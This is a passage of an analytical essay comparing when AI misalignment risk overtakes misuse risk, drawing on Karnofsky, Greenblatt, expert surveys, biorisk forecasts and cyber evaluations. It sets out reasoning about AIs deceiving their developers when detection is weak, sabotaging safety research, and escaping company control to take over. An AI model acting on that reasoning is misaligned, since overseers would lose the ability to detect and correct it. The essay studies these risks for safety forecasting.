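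In Karnofsky's phases, misalignment is the first big problem and misuse is the one that remains afterwards, which reverses the common view. The two orders are compatible because his story starts when transformative AI is a year away and barely covers what terrorists might have done with weaker models before then. A reader of the later essay raised this gap, arguing that the longer the world stays just short of transformative AI, the greater the danger that unethical people with powerful AI tools will try to take control of society and interfere with the companies working on alignment.

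Together, the essays suggest that misuse is no longer the larger risk, if it ever was, by the time the first transformative systems arrive, but that it may become the larger risk if alignment succeeds. This inference rests on what Karnofsky treats as urgent at each stage, but he might have given misalignment more space because he understood it better or because fewer people were working on it.

### Lifland and Charlotte's forecasts

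Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a co-author named Charlotte extended Karnofsky's analysis and added numerical estimates. They asked how likely Magma would be, if everything in the nearcast were true, to avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent).

Lifland's answer was 25%. He was more than 95% sure that Magma would eventually need an AI that shares human values closely enough for people to give it control of the future. He divided the 25% among four ways the company might get one: 10% for unforeseen conceptual insights, and 5% each for a mathematical theory of agents, practical techniques that turn out to be enough, and tools that let researchers find an AI's goals inside the model and replace them.

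Charlotte's answer was 56%. She assumed that it is enough for an AI to do what its operators intend, and gave a 10–60% chance that this happens without months of special work. If it doesn't, she gave Magma a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants to help fix the problem. She put the chance of success at 50–90% with such assistants and 10% without them. The midpoints of her ranges give 35% + 65% × (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%), or about 61%, close to the 56% from her full model.

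Both also gave ranges, 10–50% for Lifland and 42–78% for Charlotte. Each was 90% confident that their own estimate would end up within their range after several more months of full-time thought. Although the two had worked on the same document from the same assumptions, one put the probability of catastrophe at 75% and the other at 44%.

Neither estimate compares misalignment with misuse. Lifland and Charlotte write that a capable AI with human values would keep people safe "unless there’s misuse", and then set that possibility aside.

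They also estimated how much the number of people working on the problem matters. They wanted to know the effect of doubling the effort, but found it easier to imagine losing half of the workforce, weighted by talent. They measured the effect of that loss as the percentage by which it would reduce the chance of safety. If risk rose from 20% to 25%, for example, the chance of safety would fall from 80% to 75%, a relative loss of 6.25%.

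| | Lifland | Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe in the nearcast | 75% | 44% |
| Share of the chance of safety lost if half the workforce disappeared | 3% (range 0.5–10%) | 0.4% (range 0.1–2%) |
| Resulting risk | 75.75% | about 44.2% |

These effects are tiny. Lifland thought that success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody controls. Charlotte thought that people were fairly unlikely to be able to fix the problem, and that the existing workforce was either far too small or far larger than necessary. Amodei argued almost the opposite in November 2026, writing that the risk depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and hold back their models. If Lifland and Charlotte are right, more safety researchers would barely delay the crossover. But their figures don't test Amodei's claim directly, because they assumed a company that is already fairly cautious and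 varied only the number of people helping.

Part of their pessimism comes from a disagreement with Karnofsky about deception. He thought that even a small increase in the chance of catching it could greatly reduce an AI's incentive to try, because Magma could impose especially large penalties for kinds that are hard to detect. Lifland and Charlotte replied that Magma might badly misjudge how much it detects. Suppose deception earns an AI a reward of 1 if nobody notices, and Magma believes it catches half of all attempts and sets the penalty at 2. If Magma is right, the AI's expected reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so deceiving people isn't worthwhile. If Magma really catches only 5%, the expected reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, and an AI that knows the real rate will deceive people.

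Magma could raise the penalty, but at a 5% detection rate it would have to exceed 19. Supervisors also sometimes punish honest work by mistake. With a penalty of 19, a 5% false alarm rate would reduce the average reward for honest work to zero, and the AI might stop doing anything useful. Lifland and Charlotte conclude that heavy penalties could work only if Magma understood its AI very well and the AI cared about the reward.

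### Greenblatt's estimates at three levels of capability

Karnofsky, Lifland and Charlotte each consider a single moment. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, estimates the risk at several levels of ability, which is much closer to a risk profile. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies, among other things, how companies can safely use AIs that might be working against them.

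Greenblatt measures capability by the AI R&D multiplier. He guesses that AIs that make AI research 3 times as fast pose a misalignment risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess rises to about 5% for a 10x multiplier, and to 25% for AIs only just capable of automating AI research completely, so that humans no longer add substantial value.

"As bad as" means that someone would be willing to trade all the risks from those AIs for that chance of takeover. The figures can therefore include lesser disasters, each weighted by how bad it is compared with a takeover. A figure of 5% does not mean that AIs at the 10x level would have a 5% chance of taking over.

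Greenblatt's estimates also describe risk that is "basically unmitigated". He imagines a company that makes no special effort against severe misalignment that isn't obvious, but still does whatever is useful for other reasons. He ignores what this neglect would suggest about how the company will treat its later models. A company that took the problem seriously would face a lower risk at every capability level, but he doesn't estimate how much lower.

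The Redwood Research essay has no figures for misuse. The table below shows how likely a misuse catastrophe would have to be to match Greenblatt's estimates, for each of the three death tolls from the earlier invented example. The calculation counts a takeover as being as bad as the death of all 8 billion people.

| Capability of the AI | Greenblatt's estimate for misalignment | Matching chance if misuse kills everyone | Matching chance if misuse kills 500 million | Matching chance if misuse kills 10 million |
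|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI R&D | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4% | over 100% |
| 10x AI R&D | 5% | 5% | 80% | over 100% |
| Full automation | 25% | 25% | over 100% | over 100% |

At 3x, the misalignment risk is equivalent to 20 million expected deaths (0.25% of 8 billion), which is more than a single attack that kills 10 million would cause even if it were certain to happen. By this measure, misuse can be the larger risk at 3x only if it could kill more than 20 million people, and at full automation only if it could kill more than 2 billion. An attack just above those thresholds would have to be almost certain, and the required probability falls as the death toll rises. Comparing only the probabilities of the two catastrophes would give a different result, since a 1% chance of a biological attack is larger than Greenblatt's figure at 3x and smaller than the one at 10x.

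The 3x level may be close. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume in *AI 2027* that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. If so, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

### Why the risk rises so steeply

Greenblatt gives three reasons for the increase. The first is that more capable AIs are more likely to be severely misaligned, meaning they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. An AI that can do a lot of reasoning that people can't read is more likely to become misaligned without anyone noticing or training it out. He also expects future abilities to come increasingly from training on long tasks and from designs in which a model passes information to itself in a form other than text, both of which make misalignment more likely.

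The second reason is that people will give better AIs more to do. Greenblatt describes a world in which AIs are not yet good enough for heavier use, so humans check most of what they produce, particularly where errors would be serious. Once AIs are good enough, companies will probably run huge numbers of them with little supervision and wide access to important systems, since that will be very productive. A misaligned AI would then have many more chances to do damage.

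The third reason is that seizing power is hard. A misaligned AI would need skill to weaken a company's computer security or ruin its safety research without getting caught while still doing its assigned work. It would also need skill to escape the company's control, and more if the company had taken precautions. After escaping, it would have to outcompete humanity, which Greenblatt stresses would be difficult even if the company were completely reckless and escape were easy.

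These causes compound. If the overall risk were the product of three such factors, each would need to grow only about 2.7 times to produce the 20-fold increase between 3x and 10x. Most reasons for expecting misuse risk to grow concern the AI's abilities alone, because malicious people already exist. This is a fairly good argument that misalignment risk grows faster than misuse risk over this range, though Greenblatt doesn't make the comparison. His second factor also applies to misuse if companies give many more people access to powerful AIs.

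He expects the risk to rise most steeply around when AI can replace a large part of human intellectual work, and notes that fast progress would also make the risk rise quickly in calendar time. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier goes from 3x to 10x in five months. The figures are also not annual, and a forecaster would need to know how long AI stays at each level to convert them.

Greenblatt calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the AIs, which people will be able to examine once those AIs exist. The most important property is probably whether the AIs still reason in text that people can follow. He expects severe misalignment to become plausible (above 5% probability) substantially before the unmitigated risk passes the equivalent of a 3% chance of takeover. An AI could have dangerous goals for some time before it had the ability and opportunity to pursue them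 effectively.

He thinks this order is less likely to hold if the reasoning remains readable. Severe misalignment might then become plausible only when AIs are already extremely capable and widely used. He considers the overall risk in such worlds substantially lower, even though the warning period would be shorter.

An AI could be misaligned before it is capable enough to be dangerous. This affects how useful it is for companies to test whether a model has enough hidden reasoning ability to be plausibly misaligned. Greenblatt had seen such tests partly as a way to decide when to start worrying, but he now thinks that use is less important. He expects that by the time the risk is large, AIs will be close to automating the work of research engineers, and it will be much easier to persuade people that misalignment is a danger. The first convincing evidence of a scheming AI could therefore come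 well before misalignment overtakes misuse as the larger risk.

### Levels of technology and stages of development

A forum discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), includes a direct statement of the common view. Dalrymple proposes keeping a superintelligent AI in a secure box and releasing only plans that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a safety specification. A reader asked whether disasters that people bring on themselves weren't a separate problem from alignment. The reply, which appears to be Dalrymple's, was that people must deal with misuse first, since "catastrophic misuses become viable at a lower tech level than catastrophic accidents".

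An earlier exchange in the same discussion shows that davidad uses "accident" to mean roughly what other writers call misalignment, and that "misuse" can involve AI at any capability level, including superintelligence. Another reader had worried about AI that drives people insane through propaganda. This would be an accident if the boxed AI produced a plan that manipulates people although nobody wanted it to, and misuse if somebody deliberately removed a safeguard and gave the AI a detailed model of how human brains respond to language.

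The comment is about when the risks begin. It includes no evidence or levels, and no claim that misuse stays the smaller risk later on. It also needs some qualification, because different misuses require very different abilities. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini has ordered common worries about AI by how capable the AI would have to be. In 2025, he thought large-scale phishing required nothing much better than existing models, mass surveillance only slightly better ones, and mass unemployment quite a bit more capability. He put the fear that one person could make a bioweapon with AI's help much further along, among the worries of people who expect models to outperform humans at basically every task.

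If a model had to outperform humans at everything before it could help an individual make a bioweapon, the worst kind of individual misuse would become possible at about the same capability level as AI takeover, and misuse risk would come little or no earlier. The evidence since then favours davidad's view, at least for known weapons. Claude Opus 5.5 falls well short of outperforming humans at everything, yet Anthropic already treats it as having reached the company's threshold for those weapons.

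In another model, misalignment comes first, which seems to contradict davidad. The model divides AI development into training, deployment and diffusion, each with its own kind of risk. Misalignment arises in training, when a developer may give an AI the wrong goals without realising it. Misuse arises in deployment, when people outside the company get hold of the system. Systemic risks arise in diffusion, as AI spreads through the economy. For example, companies that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose business to ones that don't, until whole industries run in ways that nobody understands or can stop. Competition makes all three risks worse because testing slows companies down. Microsoft rushed out its first Bing chatbot, which sometimes behaved in disturbing ways, after seeing how much attention ChatGPT was getting.

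This order applies within the life of one AI system, so it implies very little about which catastrophe will happen first. The model's author says that the risks almost certainly won't arrive in sequence, and that catastrophic misuse could come before catastrophic misalignment if less powerful systems are enough for it. Developers also release one generation of AI while they train the next, so terrorists might misuse a system in 2027 while its misaligned successor is still in training.

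The stages also separate when misalignment arises from when it causes harm. A developer may create a harmful goal in training, but according to Greenblatt's second reason, the danger depends heavily on what the company later lets the AI do. Most of the misalignment risk could therefore appear during deployment or diffusion, at the same time as misuse or after it. A model used only inside the company is an exception, because it can sabotage research before any outsider can misuse it.

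### Misuse that grows with AI

Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* gives reasons to doubt that misuse risk levels off, as comparisons in which misuse comes first often assume. The invented example earlier makes this assumption by keeping annual misuse risk at 1% from the third year. Martin surveys how human decisions about transformative AI could lead to an existential catastrophe and examines eight weapons technologies that AI could improve.

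| Period | Weapons |
|---|---|
| Near-term | Bioweapons, cyberattacks |
| Intermediate | Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and control, accelerated weapons research |
| Long-term | Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons, orbital weapons |

Bioweapons and cyberattacks come first because AI helps with them mostly through software, whereas drones, which may look more frightening, have to be manufactured. Bioweapons and cyberattacks can also do enormous damage, are relatively cheap, and would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. Martin thinks people might develop many of the most dangerous abilities before AI is fully transformative.

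Misuse risk could rise in several steps as the later weapons become possible. Accelerated weapons research is especially important because it could produce weapons that are not on the list. If AI also let small groups do this research quickly and secretly, terrorists might eventually build weapons that today would require a large state programme. Misuse risk could then still be rising when AI research is fully automated, and the crossover would come later than if misuse risk had levelled off.

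More capable AI could increase or reduce the risk from misuse. Automated military command might reduce the danger in some situations by making decisions more precise and better considered. It could also make wars escalate too fast for anyone to intervene, or give attackers a new target. Better AI would also strengthen defences, and Kokotajlo expects those defences to contain most terrorists.

Martin uses a wider definition of misuse than Shah and colleagues. It covers catastrophes that result mainly from human decisions, including reckless ones, and excludes those in which an AI clearly acts against its operators. Under this definition, a government that starts a war with AI weapons built for that purpose is misusing AI, even though the developer intended that use. Since most of the long-term weapons would probably require a state's resources, the late growth in misuse risk comes largely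 from the cases this wider definition adds. Terrorist misuse could peak early while misuse by governments kept growing.

Martin considers war the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. He illustrates it with a "60-Second War" in which China and the United States, already racing to build advanced AI, develop new bioweapons, drone swarms and nuclear arms. China invades Taiwan, and the war that follows is more destructive than a nuclear war. He considers permanent worldwide totalitarianism also severe but less plausible. A gradual decay of society is the most plausible of the three and the least likely to be an existential catastrophe by itself. In one version of decay, powerful weapons become so widely available that civilisation is permanently vulnerable to anyone who wants to attack it.

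These ratings come from scores of 1 to 10 for likelihood and severity, which Martin says reflect first intuitions and not rigorous analysis. They rank misuse scenarios against each other, so a score of 7 can't be compared with Greenblatt's 5%.

The scenarios also affect one another. Martin notes that governments may need intense surveillance to stop individuals from building AI-designed weapons, and that this surveillance could become permanent and help a regime take total control. Successfully defending against terrorists could therefore increase the risk of misuse by governments, just as AI becomes capable enough for misalignment to be a serious danger.

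## Expert surveys and probability forecasts

Greenblatt estimated misalignment risk and Martin ranked kinds of misuse, but neither put the two risks on one scale. A large survey from late 2025 did so by asking experts about both. They thought misuse slightly more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the experts gave no figures for later years.

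### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

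The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

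| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the closest match to catastrophic misuse. The 17% for misalignment is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' statement that safeguards lowered the figure by 8 points to 9%. They chart the interval for the 17% without printing its bounds. It is probably about as wide as the interval for dangerous capabilities, which a similar number of experts rated, so it might run from roughly 12% to 22%. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks includes 17%, so a different sample of experts could easily have put misalignment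 first.

Ordinary safeguards reduced both figures by a little under half, so on average the experts didn't expect them to change which risk is larger. But the researchers described the safeguards in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that weapons and cyberattacks ranked high because AI is especially good at coding and most modern infrastructure depends on software. If the experts reasoned the same way, much of the 21% may concern hacking, which could cost $100 billion without killing many people.

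### Overlapping categories and different judges

The highest figure in the table, 21.5%, is for "dangerous capabilities", a category separate from misuse and misalignment. It covers AI that can deceive people, hack, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned AI or an unintended failure. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could count both here and under weapons. Because of such overlaps, the researchers warned in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against combining the figures into one total. Misuse and misalignment are only 4 points apart, so how a forecaster divided the 21.5% between them could determine which was higher.

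The experts' written comments suggest that they defined the risk categories differently. One counted deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, although soldiers deliberately use those drones as weapons. Another gave a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database as an example of misalignment, which is very different from an AI that schemes against its developer. Some thought misalignment implausible because current AI has no goals of its own.

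"Weapons and cyberattacks" includes weapons that governments build and use as their developers intended, which Shah and colleagues would not call misuse, but it leaves out seizures of power, which Amodei counts as misuse. Under Amodei's definition, some of the 18% for power centralisation would belong with misuse and widen its lead, though that 18% also covers companies simply growing rich and dominant.

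The two figures also come from partly different groups. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it, and this effect may differ between the two groups. Every expert did, however, answer one question about all 24 risks, choosing up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, and misalignment was not in the top five. These answers are better evidence than the probabilities are that the panel as a whole worried more about misuse in the years to 2030, but they don't show how much larger the experts thought that risk was.

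### A low bar for catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after testers pointed out that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Events far less severe than AI takeover still meet the higher threshold. The hijacking of the internet that Amodei warned of in September 2026, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would count as a misalignment catastrophe in the study, and so would human extinction. An expert who gave a misalignment catastrophe a 17% probability might have thought takeover almost that likely, or a hundred times less likely.

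Estimates of misuse risk have the same problem. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but an expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack and no deaths would have given the same answer. The figures therefore can't be used to calculate severity-weighted risk.

Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that produced much lower estimates, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, for a much worse catastrophe of about 800 million deaths. Even the top of that range is about one-fiftieth of the study's figure for misalignment. The stricter definition must explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) do. The study reports averages, which a few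 very worried experts can pull up.

### Earlier surveys of existential risk

An older survey asked about a much more severe outcome, existential catastrophe, and its respondents rated misalignment a more likely cause than misuse. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused such a catastrophe (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The 75 who replied divided the probability among five possible causes and "other scenarios".

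Three of the five causes were forms of misalignment. In one, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many AIs learn to seek influence and eventually take it from humans. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence over its future. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war that would not have happened without AI.

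The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. The medians for misuse and war were each between 10% and 12.5%. So these researchers thought misalignment was a more likely cause of an existential catastrophe than misuse, even if war counts as misuse. But the result depends partly on how Clarke and colleagues divided the possibilities, because each misalignment scenario alone had about the same median as misuse.

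The respondents also disagreed a great deal. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty). Several have probably changed their minds, as the survey predates ChatGPT by two years.

The two surveys suggest that misuse would be the leading cause of disasters costing $100 billion, and misalignment the leading cause of those that end humanity's prospects. This comparison is tentative because the surveys were five years apart and Clarke and colleagues drew respondents from a community that had formed largely around misalignment. Respondents also judged only what would cause a catastrophe if one happened, so the surveys give no date or overall probability.

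Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a date, but only for misalignment. Carlsmith broke the argument for AI takeover into six claims, assigned each a rough probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Thirteen months later, he raised the estimate for the same period to more than 10%. That is a far larger proportional change than the gap between misuse and misalignment in the Delphi study.

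The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, collected forecasts over more than one time horizon. Its 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts) debated the greatest threats to humanity. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is more than eight times the highest tournament estimate for a catastrophe by 2030, although extinction is a much narrower outcome. Those forecasters evidently expected most of the danger to come after 2030, beyond the period the Delphi study covers.

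*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups in the tournament thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. This doesn't show that they ranked misalignment above misuse, because a terrorist who made a pathogen with AI's help would be both a biological threat and an AI threat, and biological threats include attacks that don't involve AI. The participants also made their forecasts before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss virology.

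### Forecasts of biological attack

Forecasts of biological misuse are more precise, because they specify a type of attack, a death toll and a year. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The forecasters expected AI to make less difference, with their median rising from 0.38% to 0.7%.

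Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from one kind of attacker, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The estimate depends on six quantities:

- how many people there are with a given education
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would still get caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
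- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic (about 20% of the time)
- how many people the epidemic would kill (about 2.5 million)

Righetti then assumed that AI would improve and that nobody would take further precautions. The improved AI would let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and it would help attackers write plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory.

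| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Attempts a year per million capable biology PhDs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attempts a year per million capable science and engineering graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The last two rows are medians from simulations, so multiplying the other figures doesn't reproduce them exactly. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower medians, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

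In this model, AI multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only about seven, because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology and Righetti assumes that such people rarely try. But Amodei thinks most people with the motive now lack the skill. If all 981,000 capable people tried as often as Righetti assumes biology PhDs do, there would be about 0.29 attempts a year, and if one in five succeeded, the annual chance of an epidemic would be about 6%. Kokotajlo doubts that many groups want to make a supervirus, so he would presumably choose a figure well below Righetti's. Tests of AI models can't settle this disagreement about motives.

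Forecasters may also overestimate how much AI helps novices with lab work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial, in which novices with AI help did far worse than predicted. Superforecasters came closer than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of an outbreak in 2028.

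Dates for biological capability thresholds also depend on an assumption about how quickly AI improves. The late-2026 forecast for AI that can help experts develop new bioweapons, for instance, is based on progress in programming. In August 2025, GPT-5 succeeded half of the time on software tasks that take a person about 2¼ hours. If that length doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours around April 2026. Tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are about a quarter as long, so reaching eight hours at that success rate would take another two doublings, until December 2026. The forecast then assumes that an AI this reliable on eight-hour programming tasks would also be of real use in novel biological research. That assumption may have been too generous, since Anthropic's newest model was still below the company's novel-weapons threshold in November 2026.

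These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. An annual risk of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years, a third of the study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the forecasters' threshold of 100,000 deaths was one-tenth of the Delphi threshold. Part of the difference must come from cyberattacks, military weapons and financial losses, which the Delphi experts could count. The Delphi experts were also forecasting for different conditions.

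Righetti's figures can stand in for the misuse estimates that Greenblatt left out. Greenblatt's misalignment risk for AIs that triple the speed of AI research was equivalent to 20 million expected deaths. Lone attackers in Righetti's model cause 14,000 deaths a year, and the upper end of the range is 984,000 even if AI also helps them discover new viruses. Weighted by severity, the misalignment risk from such AIs would therefore be much larger than the misuse risk, unless states or organised groups added at least 20 times as much misuse risk as lone attackers do.

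On probability alone, which risk is larger depends on how capable the AIs are. Righetti's 1% a year is higher than Greenblatt's 0.25% for AIs that triple the speed of research, but lower than the 5% for those that make it ten times as fast. If AI spent about a year at each level, misalignment risk would overtake misuse risk somewhere between the two. This comparison is very rough, because neither author makes it and Greenblatt's percentages can include smaller disasters.

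### Finding a crossover with a survey

Many different patterns of annual risk can produce the same five-year figure. The invented annual risks below all produce totals close to those in the Delphi study.

| Year | Misuse | Misalignment, if steady | Misalignment, if rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
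| 5 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Five-year total | 21% | 17% | 17% |

An expert who expects misalignment risk to stay steady would have given the same answer as one who expects it to rise as in the last column. Misalignment risk never overtakes misuse risk in the steady case, but in the rising case it does so in the fourth year and is almost twice as large by the fifth.

Asking experts about a second date would help estimate when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. If the cumulative risk is C₁ by the first date and C₂ by the second, the risk between them, given no catastrophe by the first date, is (C₂ − C₁)/(1 − C₁). Suppose experts put the cumulative risk from misuse at 21% by 2030 and 30% by 2035, and from misalignment at 17% and 35%. The risk for 2030 to 2035 would then be about 11% for misuse and 22% for misalignment, so annual misalignment risk would have overtaken annual misuse risk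 at some point before 2035. Asking about each year separately would narrow down the date.

A survey would have to ask the same people about both risks, and researchers would have to work out the year each person expects misalignment risk to overtake misuse risk before averaging. If half the experts expected this in 2028 and half never expected it, the average risks might cross in 2032, a year none of them had predicted. A survey could also ask directly for the year in which misalignment becomes the larger risk, with "already" and "never" among the answers.

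The two categories must not overlap, so a survey needs a rule for mixed cases, such as a terrorist working with a rogue AI. It could classify these by who first intended the harm. Experts could then give estimates for several levels of severity, perhaps a million deaths, a hundred million deaths and permanent loss of human control. This would show whether they rate misuse as the greater risk for smaller disasters and misalignment as the greater risk for larger ones, as the 2020 and 2025 surveys seem to suggest.

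Asking experts about the risk at specific levels of AI capability would separate disagreement about how dangerous AI is from disagreement about when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute has already done this for biology by asking how the risk in 2028 would change if AI passed particular tests. Researchers could similarly ask experts to estimate the annual risk of each kind of catastrophe once AI makes AI research 3 times as fast, 10 times as fast, or fully automatic, and to say when they expect AI to reach each level. The answers would still be guesses about events that have never happened. Many people would struggle to choose between 0.1% and 0.5%, and at the lower capability levels a difference of that size could determine which risk is larger.

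## Incidents and experiments set against the predictions

By December 2026, some of the dates in these forecasts had passed. The period Amodei gave the Senate for large-scale misuse ended in July 2026, and *AI 2027* includes guesses about what models could do in late 2025 and January 2027. AI can have a dangerous ability that no one has used to do harm, and harmful use can fall short of a catastrophe.

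### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Amodei worried most about biology in 2023, and a large experiment on AI assistance in biology began just before the period he named. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease.

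Half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

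AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

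So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much the models would help them.

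The trial may overstate or understate the danger from AI. An attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants. But a determined attacker might get more help from the models than participants with four hours of training did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 had suggested a doubling or tripling of success in some areas. A doubling is within the trial's interval and a tripling is just outside it. Anthropic may have measured different tasks or more skilled people, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

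### Hacking ability since Claude Mythos Preview

The evidence on hacking is stronger, and models have improved quickly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, warning of a leap in its ability to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to write such programs. It puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

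Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage, so people may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

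Although some people thought the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model was excessive, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes someone who said that the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones, which lowered the barrier to entry. Less skilled attackers could therefore misuse it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

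The institute then spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
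| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive said it had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". The institute also said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety policy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

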